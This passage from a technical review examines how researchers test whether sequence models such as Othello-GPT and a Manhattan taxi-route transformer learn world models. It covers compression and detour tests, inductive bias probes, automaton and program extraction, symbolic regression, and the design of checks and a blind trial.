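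Detours also made the models produce fewer valid routes. The researchers randomly replaced some of a model's turns with other legal ones that still allowed it to reach the destination. With 1% of turns replaced, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 8%. With 75% replaced, the random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time, or 51% when the replacement was always the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability.

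### Othello-GPT passes, but its championship version fails

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two Othello models from Li and colleagues. The last two columns show the share of games without an illegal move when random legal moves replaced some of the model's choices.

| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games, 1% detours | Valid games, 10% detours |
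|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Researchers have read and edited the board most successfully in the model trained on random games, so here the internal evidence matches the evidence from outputs.

The championship model's compression score is harder to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity note that training on strong play doesn't let a model distinguish illegal moves from bad ones, a problem MuZero's policy shares. The order of moves may also hint at the players' skill, which could reasonably change the prediction even if the board is the same.

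Neither point accounts for the model's failure on detours, where it made illegal moves. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, a 60-move game has a 55% chance of having none, and the model made no illegal moves in games without detours. Only 66% of all games were valid, so it must have made an illegal move in about three quarters of the games with a detour.

### How much depends on the threshold

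Balogh and Jelasity object that the threshold ε is "ad hoc", and one reason for their adversarial sequences is to avoid needing one. If a legal turn gets a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after another, the pair fails at ε = 0.01, even though the two predictions are almost the same. Vafa and colleagues tried other thresholds, with these results for the random-walk model:

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
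|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

(This was a smaller run, so the compression score at 0.01 differs slightly from the main result.) They argue that their conclusion holds because no threshold gives three perfect scores. That is true, but the model looks much better at 0.0001 than at the threshold they used for their main result. The objection doesn't apply to the two shortest-path models, whose distinction scores stay below 0.5 at every threshold.

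The compression score is also hard to interpret because a single disagreement fails a pair. If disagreements occurred independently on 2.3% of continuations, the model would fail half of its pairs, because 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.5. A score of 0.50 could therefore mean that the model is slightly inconsistent everywhere or very inconsistent for half of the states.

Training time also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) found that performance hadn't levelled off after one pass through the random walks, the amount of training used in the original study. After six passes, an ordinary transformer scored 0.65 on compression and produced valid routes 85% of the time with 75% random detours. These scores rose to 0.71 and 95% with an added loss that trains the model's activations to be predictable from the previous activations and the latest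 move. Another training method scored only 0.32 on compression but 87% on detours, so a low compression score doesn't always mean poor performance on detours.

### A good map on which the model loses its place

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the original random-walk model and found a mostly accurate map. They computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the activations over many visits and subtracting the overall average. After layer 18 of 48, these directions identified the current intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

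They also showed that the model uses these directions. In each test, the taxi was one move from its destination. They edited the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection, also one move away but requiring a different turn. The model chose the correct turn for the new intersection in 93% of 200 tests, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the edit used the directions of random intersections.

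One test of whether the model represents streets was to insert an intersection's direction, give the model a legal move and check which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection's direction grew most for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was in the top five for 93.3%. This is direct evidence that the model learned a transition function, although an imperfect one.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the model's mistakes to interference. The 4,516 intersection directions they found lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they overlap, and a signal for one intersection partly activates others. If the signal for the true intersection weakens, the signal for a wrong one can exceed it, and the model may then choose a turn that is legal only at the wrong intersection.

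This happens mainly late in a long journey, when the destination is still far away. Positions with at least 60 moves behind them and at least 20 to go make up 0.1% of positions in ordinary routes. In journeys like those used to reconstruct the map, they make up 5.4% of positions but account for 57.4% of the journeys that end in an illegal move.

The reconstructed map doesn't show whether the model has a wrong map or has lost its place on a correct one, because the program adds a false street in both cases. The control with random errors doesn't separate the two cases either, because it doesn't concentrate errors in the situations where the model gets lost.

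Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. Both routes in every pair decoded to the correct intersection, including the 94 pairs that failed. To find out what causes the failures, they kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination:

| Moves to destination | Typical length of continuation | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression score |
|---|---|---|---|
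| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.817 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

A longer continuation has more chances to fall below the threshold, which could explain some of the decline. But length can't explain the drop from 0.700 to 0.167, because the continuations in those rows are about equally long. More likely, the model starts with the correct state and then loses track of it.

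This reply changes the explanation for the test result, but the random-walk model still doesn't behave like the automaton. Reinforcing the correct position after every move raised its compression score only from 0.524 to 0.691, so either the edit was imperfect or something else also goes wrong.

The models trained on shortest paths do seem to lack a good map. In those models, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. The earlier probes' figures of 91% and 92% are far higher, but they measure something different. They come from a fitted probe and average over positions in ordinary routes, where a few busy intersections may account for many of the positions.

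### Testing what a model learns from a few examples

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, introduced the inductive bias probe, which tests how a model learns a new task. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the examples fit many. Despite its name, this probe doesn't read activations. It works as follows:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
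2. Choose 100 sequences and label each one according to the state it leads to.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these examples, meaning that its training continues on the new task.
4. Record its predictions for other sequences.
5. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

On the line, position 3 might get the label 0. A model that uses the robot's position should learn this from one or two sequences that end at 3 and then predict 0 for all the others. The two scores start from these probabilities:

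R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

R-IB measures whether the model respects the state, and D-IB whether it distinguishes between states. Different states get the same random label half of the time, so the raw D-IB of a perfect model would be 0.5. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 means no information about the state. (One of their appendices describes the scale the other way round, but only this version fits their results.)

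They tested a transformer and four types of network that process a sequence step by step. For comparison, they ran the same test on untrained copies, which learned the random labels without first learning to predict moves. The table gives R-IB, then D-IB.

| Design | Line, untrained | Line, trained | Othello, untrained | Othello, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346, 0.749 | 0.574, 0.803 | 0.228, 0.990 | 0.632, 0.797 |
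| LSTM | 0.456, 0.718 | 0.782, 0.921 | 0.438, 0.681 | 0.563, 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268, 0.742 | 0.483, 0.677 | 0.708, 0.843 | 0.703, 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260, 0.771 | 0.571, 0.866 | 0.303, 0.929 | 0.682, 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244, 0.785 | 0.617, 0.864 | 0.468, 0.896 | 0.653, 0.694 |

On the five-position line, training on moves raised R-IB for every design, but the transformer still had the lowest score after training. Scores were higher on shorter lines.

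The trained models are good at predicting legal moves. In Othello, their top prediction is legal about 90% of the time according to the paper's main text, but 99.2% to 99.9% of the time according to its appendix. The higher figures are probably right, since the main text also gives "nearly 100%" elsewhere. On the line, the top prediction is legal 100% of the time, but a model that always predicted "stay" would also achieve this.

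### What the Othello scores measure

The strangest result in the table is that, for Othello, an untrained transformer scores as well as a trained one on R-IB and better on D-IB. An untrained network can't contain a model of the game, so it must be possible to score well without one.

A network could take a shortcut by using the squares that players have filled. Two sequences that lead to the same board always fill the same squares, so a network that learned labels from the list of filled squares would treat them alike. Vafa and colleagues tried to prevent this by using 210 ten-move openings that all lead to the same board. But they also tested the positions along the way, where the shortcut would still work because two openings may well have filled different squares after, for example, six moves.

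The scores also depend on the number of examples. As the number increased from 10 to 100 to 500, the trained transformer's R-IB fell from 0.862 to 0.703 to 0.578, and its D-IB rose from 0.363 to 0.624 to 0.853.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on three ordinary questions about the board: whether there are more black or white discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether Black has more discs along the edges. For all five designs, networks that had first learned to predict moves did better than untrained ones on all three questions, so training on moves teaches them something useful about the board. On the first question, the transformer's accuracy was 95.6% with that training and 75.4% without it.

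The paper reports that networks with better inductive bias scores do better on these questions, with correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 for accuracy. But it gives the correlations without their signs. Recalculating them from the paper's tables, using R-IB/(1 − D-IB) for all ten networks, gives almost exactly the same numbers but negative, which means networks with better scores did worse on the new questions. The strongest correlation shrinks from −0.96 to about −0.4 when the untrained RNN is excluded. With or without that network, these results don't support using the scores to predict how well a network will learn new tasks about the board.

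### Grouping boards by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suggest that if the models don't generalise by the full state, they may generalise by the set of legal next moves, which would put positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line in one group. They split D-IB into two scores, one for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and one for pairs with different legal moves. For the Othello transformer, D-IB was 0.458 with the same legal moves and 0.625 with different ones. All five designs scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves, both in Othello and on the line.

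In another experiment, Mamba models were fine-tuned to output the whole board. Even when a model's board was wrong, it often had the same legal moves as the real one.

These results fit a network that learns only as much about the board as it needs for its next prediction. However, boards with the same legal moves may also be similar in other ways, such as the number of discs. The paper doesn't give the split scores for untrained networks, which would show how much of the difference comes from these other similarities.

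Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the Manhattan model. They sorted intersections by legal turns into 104 groups. For 91% of intersections, the direction representing the intersection was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. The model also had a detailed map that represented nearly every intersection separately.

Grouping intersections by their legal turns helps the model, because confusing two intersections in the same group doesn't immediately cause an illegal move. In a smaller model examined throughout training, these groups appeared before the individual intersections became distinct. Such grouping is therefore not evidence that a model lacks the full state.

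The same 2025 paper reports a similar failure in a model of planetary orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces that failure to how the model encoded positions and how much of the past it could use.

### How a model can pass a board probe and fail these tests

A probe succeeds if the state is somewhere in the activations, whatever else they contain. The output tests also require the predictions to depend on the state alone. Imagine a network that perfectly stores both the robot's position on the line and its latest move. At position 2, it gives "left" a probability of 0.02 if the robot has just moved right and 0.005 if it has just stayed put. A probe for the position would be 100% accurate, and neither prediction rules out "left" completely. But the network would fail the compression test with ε = 0.01, because only the first probability is above that threshold.

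The same network could fail the inductive bias probe for a different reason. Fine-tuning on only 100 examples might link the labels to the latest move instead of the position, especially if the latest move happens to predict the labels well.

Learning random labels is also an odd task for a network that stores an Othello board square by square. Two boards that differ by one disc have nearly the same activations, so after a few examples the network will tend to give them the same label. This lowers D-IB, even though the network represents both boards correctly. This may be why Othello transformers trained only to predict moves can score 0.98 or more on all three 2024 tests but only 0.703 and 0.624 on the 2025 ones.

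Probes and output tests may also cover different situations. Researchers usually test probes on ordinary sequences, while compression tests and detours take the model into unusual ones. So it helps to read the state when the model makes a mistake, as Beckmann and colleagues did for 1,681 illegal turns by the Manhattan model. In at least 53% of them, a wrong intersection had the strongest signal. In another 24%, the true intersection still had the strongest signal, but weaker signals from wrong ones made the illegal turn more likely. Someone reconstructing the rules from outputs alone would record these turns as streets that don't exist.

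## Writing the rules down and checking them

Probes, neuron formulas and output tests give information about the rules a network has learned, but researchers still have to turn that information into a description of the rules that can be used without the network. They have mainly written these descriptions as automata, programs or formulas. They then have to check the description against both the network and the real environment.

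### Extracting an automaton

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) presents a method for extracting a deterministic finite automaton from a trained recurrent network. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector, the hidden state, after each symbol. The networks in the paper classify whole sequences by whether they belong to some set, such as the legal sequences of a game. The method takes the trained network, its list of symbols, one sequence that the network accepts and one that it rejects.

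The method relies on L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L* builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query:

- Membership: is this sequence in the set?
- Equivalence: does this automaton describe the set exactly? If not, give a counterexample, meaning a sequence that it gets wrong.

The robot on a line of five positions starts at position 1. The first automaton that L* proposes might treat every move to the left as illegal, which the counterexample "right, left" disproves. The next might distinguish position 1 from the other positions but treat any move to the left as leading back to position 1. This automaton rejects the legal sequence "right, right, left, left", so L* has to separate position 2 from position 3. Further counterexamples separate the remaining positions.

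A network can answer membership queries directly, because researchers only need to run the sequence through it. Equivalence queries are harder, since nobody can test every sequence. Weiss and colleagues answer them approximately, using the network's hidden states:

1. Put all hidden states into a single group.
2. Explore the network's groups and the proposed automaton in parallel, one symbol at a time.
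3. If one group corresponds to two different states of the automaton, find a continuation that should separate those states, and run it through the network.
4. If the network disagrees with the automaton, return that sequence as a counterexample. If the network agrees, the grouping was too coarse, so split the group and start again.

Every counterexample shows a real difference between the automaton and the network. But the search can end too early, so an automaton that passes may still differ from the network somewhere.

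The method works well on small languages. In 54 tests on networks trained on randomly generated automata, it recovered the original language exactly 36 times. Using the network's hidden states to search for counterexamples helps. On a network trained to recognise balanced parentheses, the extracted automaton agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training sequences and handled parentheses nested up to eight deep. When Weiss and colleagues instead searched by random sampling, which uses only the network's answers, agreement was 87% and the automaton handled parentheses nested up to two deep.

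The main limitation is that an automaton lists every state separately. An Othello board has up to 3⁶⁴ arrangements, or about 3 × 10³⁰, and an automaton would need a separate state for each arrangement that allows different continuations. The Othello rulebook avoids this by using variables, so "the next squares are yours" covers a huge number of boards. Automata therefore work well for environments with few states, or for one small part of a larger environment.

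*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) extends the approach to transformers. A weighted automaton attaches a number to each transition, so it can assign a probability to a sequence rather than only accept or reject it. The paper proves that a recurrent network can reproduce a transformer's attention exactly by keeping running totals, and that a weighted automaton can approximate that recurrent network with controlled error. It also gives a test for whether some weighted automaton comes close to matching a model, using only samples of the model's output.

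### Turning a network into a program

A program can use variables and loops, so a few lines can cover many states. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, developed a method called MIPS that produces Python code from a recurrent network. It starts from examples of a task, such as pairs of binary numbers and their sums:

1. Train networks of many sizes on the examples and look for the smallest one that makes no mistakes.
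2. Simplify its weights without changing its behaviour, mainly by choosing better coordinates for the hidden state, and round weights that are almost whole numbers.
3. Collect the hidden states and look for clusters or a regular grid. Label each cluster with bits (0 or 1) or whole numbers.
4. Write the network's update as a lookup table on these labels, and search for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table.
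5. Insert the formulas into a Python loop.

In step 3, for example, a network might store a whole number as one of the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between these are all multiples of 1.5, and the values equal 1.5 × 1 + 0.2, 1.5 × 2 + 0.2, 1.5 × 4 + 0.2 and 1.5 × 5 + 0.2, so the stored numbers are 1, 2, 4 and 5.

For binary addition, 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits. One turned out to be the latest digit of the answer and the other the carry. If b is the carry and c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, the extracted rules are:

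new digit = 1 if an odd number of b, c and d are 1, otherwise 0

new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

With no carry coming in, adding 1 and 1 gives a digit of 0 and a carry of 1. This is the usual way to add on paper, and it is also a small transition function. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a tool for checking programs mathematically, to prove that the code adds any two binary numbers correctly. Being open to such proofs is a major advantage of written rules, because tests on a network cover only the cases someone tries.

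The choice of coordinates in step 2 affects whether people can use the result. Without this step, MIPS produced code full of constants such as 198 and 483 for a network that adds the last five numbers in a list. With it, the code stored the last five numbers and added them.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including three of four based on Newton's laws of motion. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model given only examples, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. But GPT-4 Turbo was given just one pair of ten-number lists at a time, with three attempts per task, so the comparison is a weak test of what someone could learn without the network. MIPS failed when noise put wrong entries in the lookup table, and when the network used continuous quantities instead of a finite set of states. MIPS also trained its own networks to be as small as possible, which researchers can't do if they want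 to understand an agent that already exists.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start from ordinary small transformers instead. They first rewrite the whole network as a program in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The program has a separate variable for each path that information can take through the layers. If a certain simplification of the network holds exactly, the program behaves identically to the network, but it can be enormous. For a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines. They then remove every part that makes little difference to the output and replace the remaining parts with simple operations where possible, which reduced this program to three lines.

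One of their programs is a complete legality rule. The network had learned which symbols may come next in a string of parentheses nested at most four deep. The extracted program calculates what share of the string so far consists of opening parentheses, closing parentheses and the marker at the start. Its rules are:

- An opening parenthesis is legal if (opening share − closing share) < 4 × marker share.
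- A closing parenthesis is legal if the opening share is larger than the closing share.
- The string may end if the two shares are equal.

After the marker and "(()", the shares are 2/4 opening, 1/4 closing and 1/4 marker. The opening share exceeds the closing share by 1/4, which is less than four times the marker's share, so another opening parenthesis is legal. A closing parenthesis is also legal, but the string can't end yet. Because there is only one marker, the first rule is equivalent to requiring that fewer than four parentheses are open.

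Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program matched all of the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. On languages like this one, they succeeded for 9 of the 14 networks that still worked on strings longer than those in training, and for none of the 3 that didn't. They interpret the failures on those 3 as a sign that the networks use no short algorithm. This could be a problem for Othello-GPT if its flipping rule is a collection of approximate local rules. But a failed extraction doesn't prove that no short program exists, because the initial simplification can also fail, as it did for a network trained on parentheses nested up to three deep. The method worked for depths of two, four and twelve.

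Other recent work makes extraction easier by changing the network. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts readable programs from a "Discrete Transformer". In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models wrote the networks' weights directly instead of training them on data. OpenAI's Astra wrote a network that plays the video game Breakout, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, translated the weights into Python code that matched the network in every game state. Astra's network used only 4% of its available weights, while a network trained in the usual way used nearly all of them, so translating a trained network would probably be much harder. The agents doing the translation also had the rules of Breakout, and they recovered a strategy for playing the game rather than its rules.

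### Fitting a formula to a model of the planets

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. It takes a table of quantities, such as masses and distances, with a value to predict for each row. The program combines the quantities using operations such as addition, division and sine, keeps the formulas that fit best, and modifies them to find better ones. It returns one or more formulas, usually with a trade-off between accuracy and length.

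Vafa and colleagues used it in a 2025 study to test whether a transformer that predicts the movement of planets had learned Newton's law of gravitation. By this law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained a copy of the transformer further to predict the strength of the force on a planet, using examples from 10,000 solar systems. Finally, they used symbolic regression to find a formula that gives the copy's predicted forces from the true masses and distances, separately for each of five random samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies.

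| Source of the predicted forces | Formula found (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| Newton's law, for comparison | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Transformer, galaxy 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Transformer, galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Transformer, galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Transformer, galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Transformer, galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

All five formulas are wrong, and no two are alike. The formulas for galaxies 2, 3 and 5 don't include the distance and can only take values between 0.54 and 1. Under Newton's law, by contrast, the sun pulls a planet ten times as far away with a hundredth of the force.

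Vafa and colleagues trained another model to predict forces from the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression then found Newton's law in all five galaxies, so the search program did not cause the earlier failure.

The formulas describe the outputs of a copy of the original transformer after further training on a different task, so they don't show how the original predicts positions. Like the inductive bias scores from the same study, they show what the model learns from new examples. They might not describe the copy well either, since symbolic regression returns its best formula even when no simple formula fits. We would expect five unrelated formulas if the copy's errors followed no simple law.

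Liu and colleagues argue that the original transformer could hardly have computed the force, because it lacked an accurate map of space. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no built-in information that neighbouring tokens represented neighbouring places. The best linear prediction of the coordinates from its token vectors had an R² of only 0.86. The researchers trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use.

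| Positions available | R² for reading the force | R² for reading the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

Two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is the state used in Newton's laws. With 100 positions, the transformer's predictions are more accurate, and it seems to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue along it, as Kepler did before Newton. Newton's law and Kepler's ellipses are both correct for these orbits, so a researcher can't tell from correctness alone which one describes a given network. Liu and colleagues read these quantities with linear probes and didn't extract an equation.

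### Scoring a description twice

A rule description needs two scores on the same test cases. Faithfulness is the share of cases where the description agrees with the network, and correctness is the share where it agrees with the environment.

If a network is right in 99% of cases and a description agrees with it in 98%, the description must be right in at least 97%, because it can be wrong only where the network is wrong or where the two disagree. On cases the network gets right, the description's faithfulness and correctness scores are identical. The parentheses network made no mistakes on its training sequences, so the automaton's 99.98% was both its faithfulness and its correctness on those sequences.

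The scores conflict when the network makes a mistake. While extracting that automaton, Weiss and colleagues found that the network accepted a sequence with unbalanced parentheses. L* treats the network's answers as the truth, so it revises the automaton to accept the sequence too, which makes the automaton more faithful to the network but less correct.

Weiss and colleagues also trained a network to recognise simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly, but the search for counterexamples soon showed that it accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign. A rule that requires an @ sign is therefore correct about email addresses but not faithful to the network. They couldn't extract a good automaton from this network. After about three minutes, the method proposed one with 134 states that was barely better than chance on the training examples.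 The attempt was still useful because it revealed mistakes that the ordinary test had missed.

To tell the two scores apart, researchers therefore need test cases where the network is wrong. Othello-GPT makes few mistakes in ordinary games, but attacks like those of Balogh and Jelasity can find more. A description that makes the same mistakes as the network probably came from the network, but if it gives the right answer wherever the network is wrong, the researcher may have supplied the rule.

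### How much checking is enough

How much checking a description needs depends on how often its missing rules matter. Aguilar Martín's 2026 study of the missing tiebreak gives a way to calculate this. In that study, a language model wrote the game's code, so the code was not extracted from an agent.

To pass the check, the code had to predict every transition of the real game correctly in a sample of about 40 random games. Of 20 programs written from the incomplete rules, 9 passed. They scored 34.5% against an opponent that planned with the true rules, compared with 49.9% in an even match. Because these programs may have had other faults, the missing rule's effect on play is measured with the agent built to lack only the tiebreak. That agent scored 40.4%, which is 9.1 percentage points below the 49.5% of an even match.

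The chance that a check misses a rule depends on the rule's rarity, r, which is the share of random games in which the rule would reveal the error. If the games are independent, each misses the rule with probability 1 − r, and all N games miss it with probability (1 − r)^N. The expected harm is therefore

expected harm = play cost × (1 − r)^N

The tiebreak has a rarity of about 2.5%, or 76 in 3,000 random games.

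| Random games checked | Chance of missing the tiebreak | Expected loss in score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36% | 3.3 percentage points |
| 120 | 4.6% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.05 percentage points |

The expected loss averages over checks that catch the error and checks that miss it, but when a check misses it, the loss is still the full 9.1 points. Reducing the chance of a miss to 1% takes about 4.6/r games, where r is the fraction of random games in which the rule matters. That is 180 games for the tiebreak but 46,000 for a rule that matters in one random game in 10,000.

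In practice, nobody knows the rarity of a rule they haven't discovered. Another result in the study doesn't require it. Suppose a description is finished before the check begins, and it makes no mistakes in N random games. Then, with confidence 1 − δ, the share of random games that would reveal any mistake is at most

ln(1/δ) / N

At 95% confidence, this is 7.5% for 40 games and 1.5% for 200. Aguilar Martín proved the result for code that infers hidden information, such as an opponent's cards, but the same argument applies to transitions. The guarantee covers only the kind of play used in the check, and skilled players may reach rare situations far more often than random players.

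Checking skilled games can therefore be much more efficient. About half of games between competent players are decided by the tiebreak, so a check of ten such games would miss it only about 0.1% of the time. Aguilar Martín designed a game called Beacon to show the problem. A program with a faulty function for inferring hidden information made no mistakes in 8,156 comparisons from 2,000 random games of Beacon, but it lost every game it played. Replacing one of the random games with a skilled one revealed four mistakes.

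Skilled games alone aren't enough to check a description of the rules. Skilled players avoid bad moves and never attempt illegal ones, so a description that got those moves wrong could still pass. A thorough check also needs random games and positions chosen to test each rule in the description.

Even after a check finds a mistake, more examples may not fix it. In 120 runs, Aguilar Martín had language models program the game from rules that left out the tiebreak. The models got 40 to 200 sample games at first and new games after each failed check, but none of their programs included the tiebreak. In 12 more runs, the feedback showed the correct result next to the program's wrong one, and the models still didn't work out the rule. When the rules text included the tiebreak, the model coded it correctly on the first attempt.

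### A blind trial

In nearly all of the studies described so far, the researchers already knew the rules they were looking for. A blind trial could remove this weakness. One team, the organisers, would create new games and train networks on them. A second team, the investigators, would try to recover the rules from the networks without being told them. A third, the rivals, would try to recover the rules using only records of games.

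The organisers would start by drawing the rules at random. *MetaOthello* divides a game into a starting board, a legality rule and an update rule, which is a good template, and the organisers could add the reward and the ending. They should scramble the names of the squares so that nobody can recognise a familiar game from its opening moves. At least one rule in each game should be rare in random play but important in skilled play, like the tiebreak.

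The investigators would get the same records as the rivals, plus the trained network. Any advantage they had would then come from the network, luck or skill, so the trial needs many games to average out luck, and the teams should swap roles to control for skill. The investigators wouldn't know the rules needed to calculate the true board, so they couldn't train a probe on it and would have to find the state variables themselves.

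The rivals need to be strong. How much they could achieve today depends on how familiar the game is. When Aguilar Martín gave language models sample games without any rules, none of five attempts passed the check on either of two unfamiliar games. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful method for learning from records alone. A language model extracts possible rules from past interactions, compares successes with failures to find missing conditions, and links each rule to its evidence. A second model then uses these notes to simulate the environment. To test the simulation, Long and colleagues take actions chosen inside it, replay them in the real environment, and check whether they are still valid. A rival team could use the same approach but write its conclusions as code.

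The number of game records matters too. A network learns about its environment from its training games, so a rival with all of those games and unlimited time could in principle learn the same rules. The organisers should therefore repeat the trial with, for example, 100, 10,000 and 1 million games. If rivals with 1 million games do as well as investigators with 10,000 games and the network, access to the network made up for having about 990,000 fewer games.

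Both teams would submit their rules as code before seeing any test positions. Because the organisers know the environment's actual rules, they can create positions that test each one instead of waiting for it to come up by chance.

| Part of the rules | What to randomise | Score on unfamiliar play |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Opening discs and first player | Whether the opening position is exactly right |
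| Legal actions | Whether a move must flank a disc, touch one or meet some other condition | Share of positions where the full list of legal moves is right |
| Transition | Whether flanked discs flip, disappear or stay | Share of moves after which the whole board is right, with rare effects scored separately |
| Reward | Whether the most discs, the fewest or certain squares win | Share of finished games with the right result |
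| Ending | No legal moves, a move limit or a completed row | Accuracy on equal numbers of finished and unfinished positions |

The last row uses equal numbers of finished and unfinished positions because code that always answered "not finished" would otherwise be right about 98% of the time in a 60-move game.

To score transitions directly, the organisers would have to tell both teams how to write down a board, which gives away part of the answer. Otherwise, they can only check whether the code gives the right legal moves, rewards and endings after long sequences of moves. The reward score also makes sense only for agents such as MuZero that receive rewards, because the training data for a network trained only on lists of moves, like Othello-GPT, doesn't include who won.

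The organisers should also compare each description with the network, especially on positions where the network is wrong. If the investigators' code reproduces the network's mistakes more often than the rivals' code does, the investigators probably got their rules from the network.

Finally, the same search program should use each team's code to play against an opponent that has the true rules, because an error that looks small in the other scores can lose many matches. Testing on a single game is weak evidence, since either team might guess its rules by luck. If the two teams were equally good, the investigators would do better in 15 or more of 20 independently drawn games only about 2% of the time.
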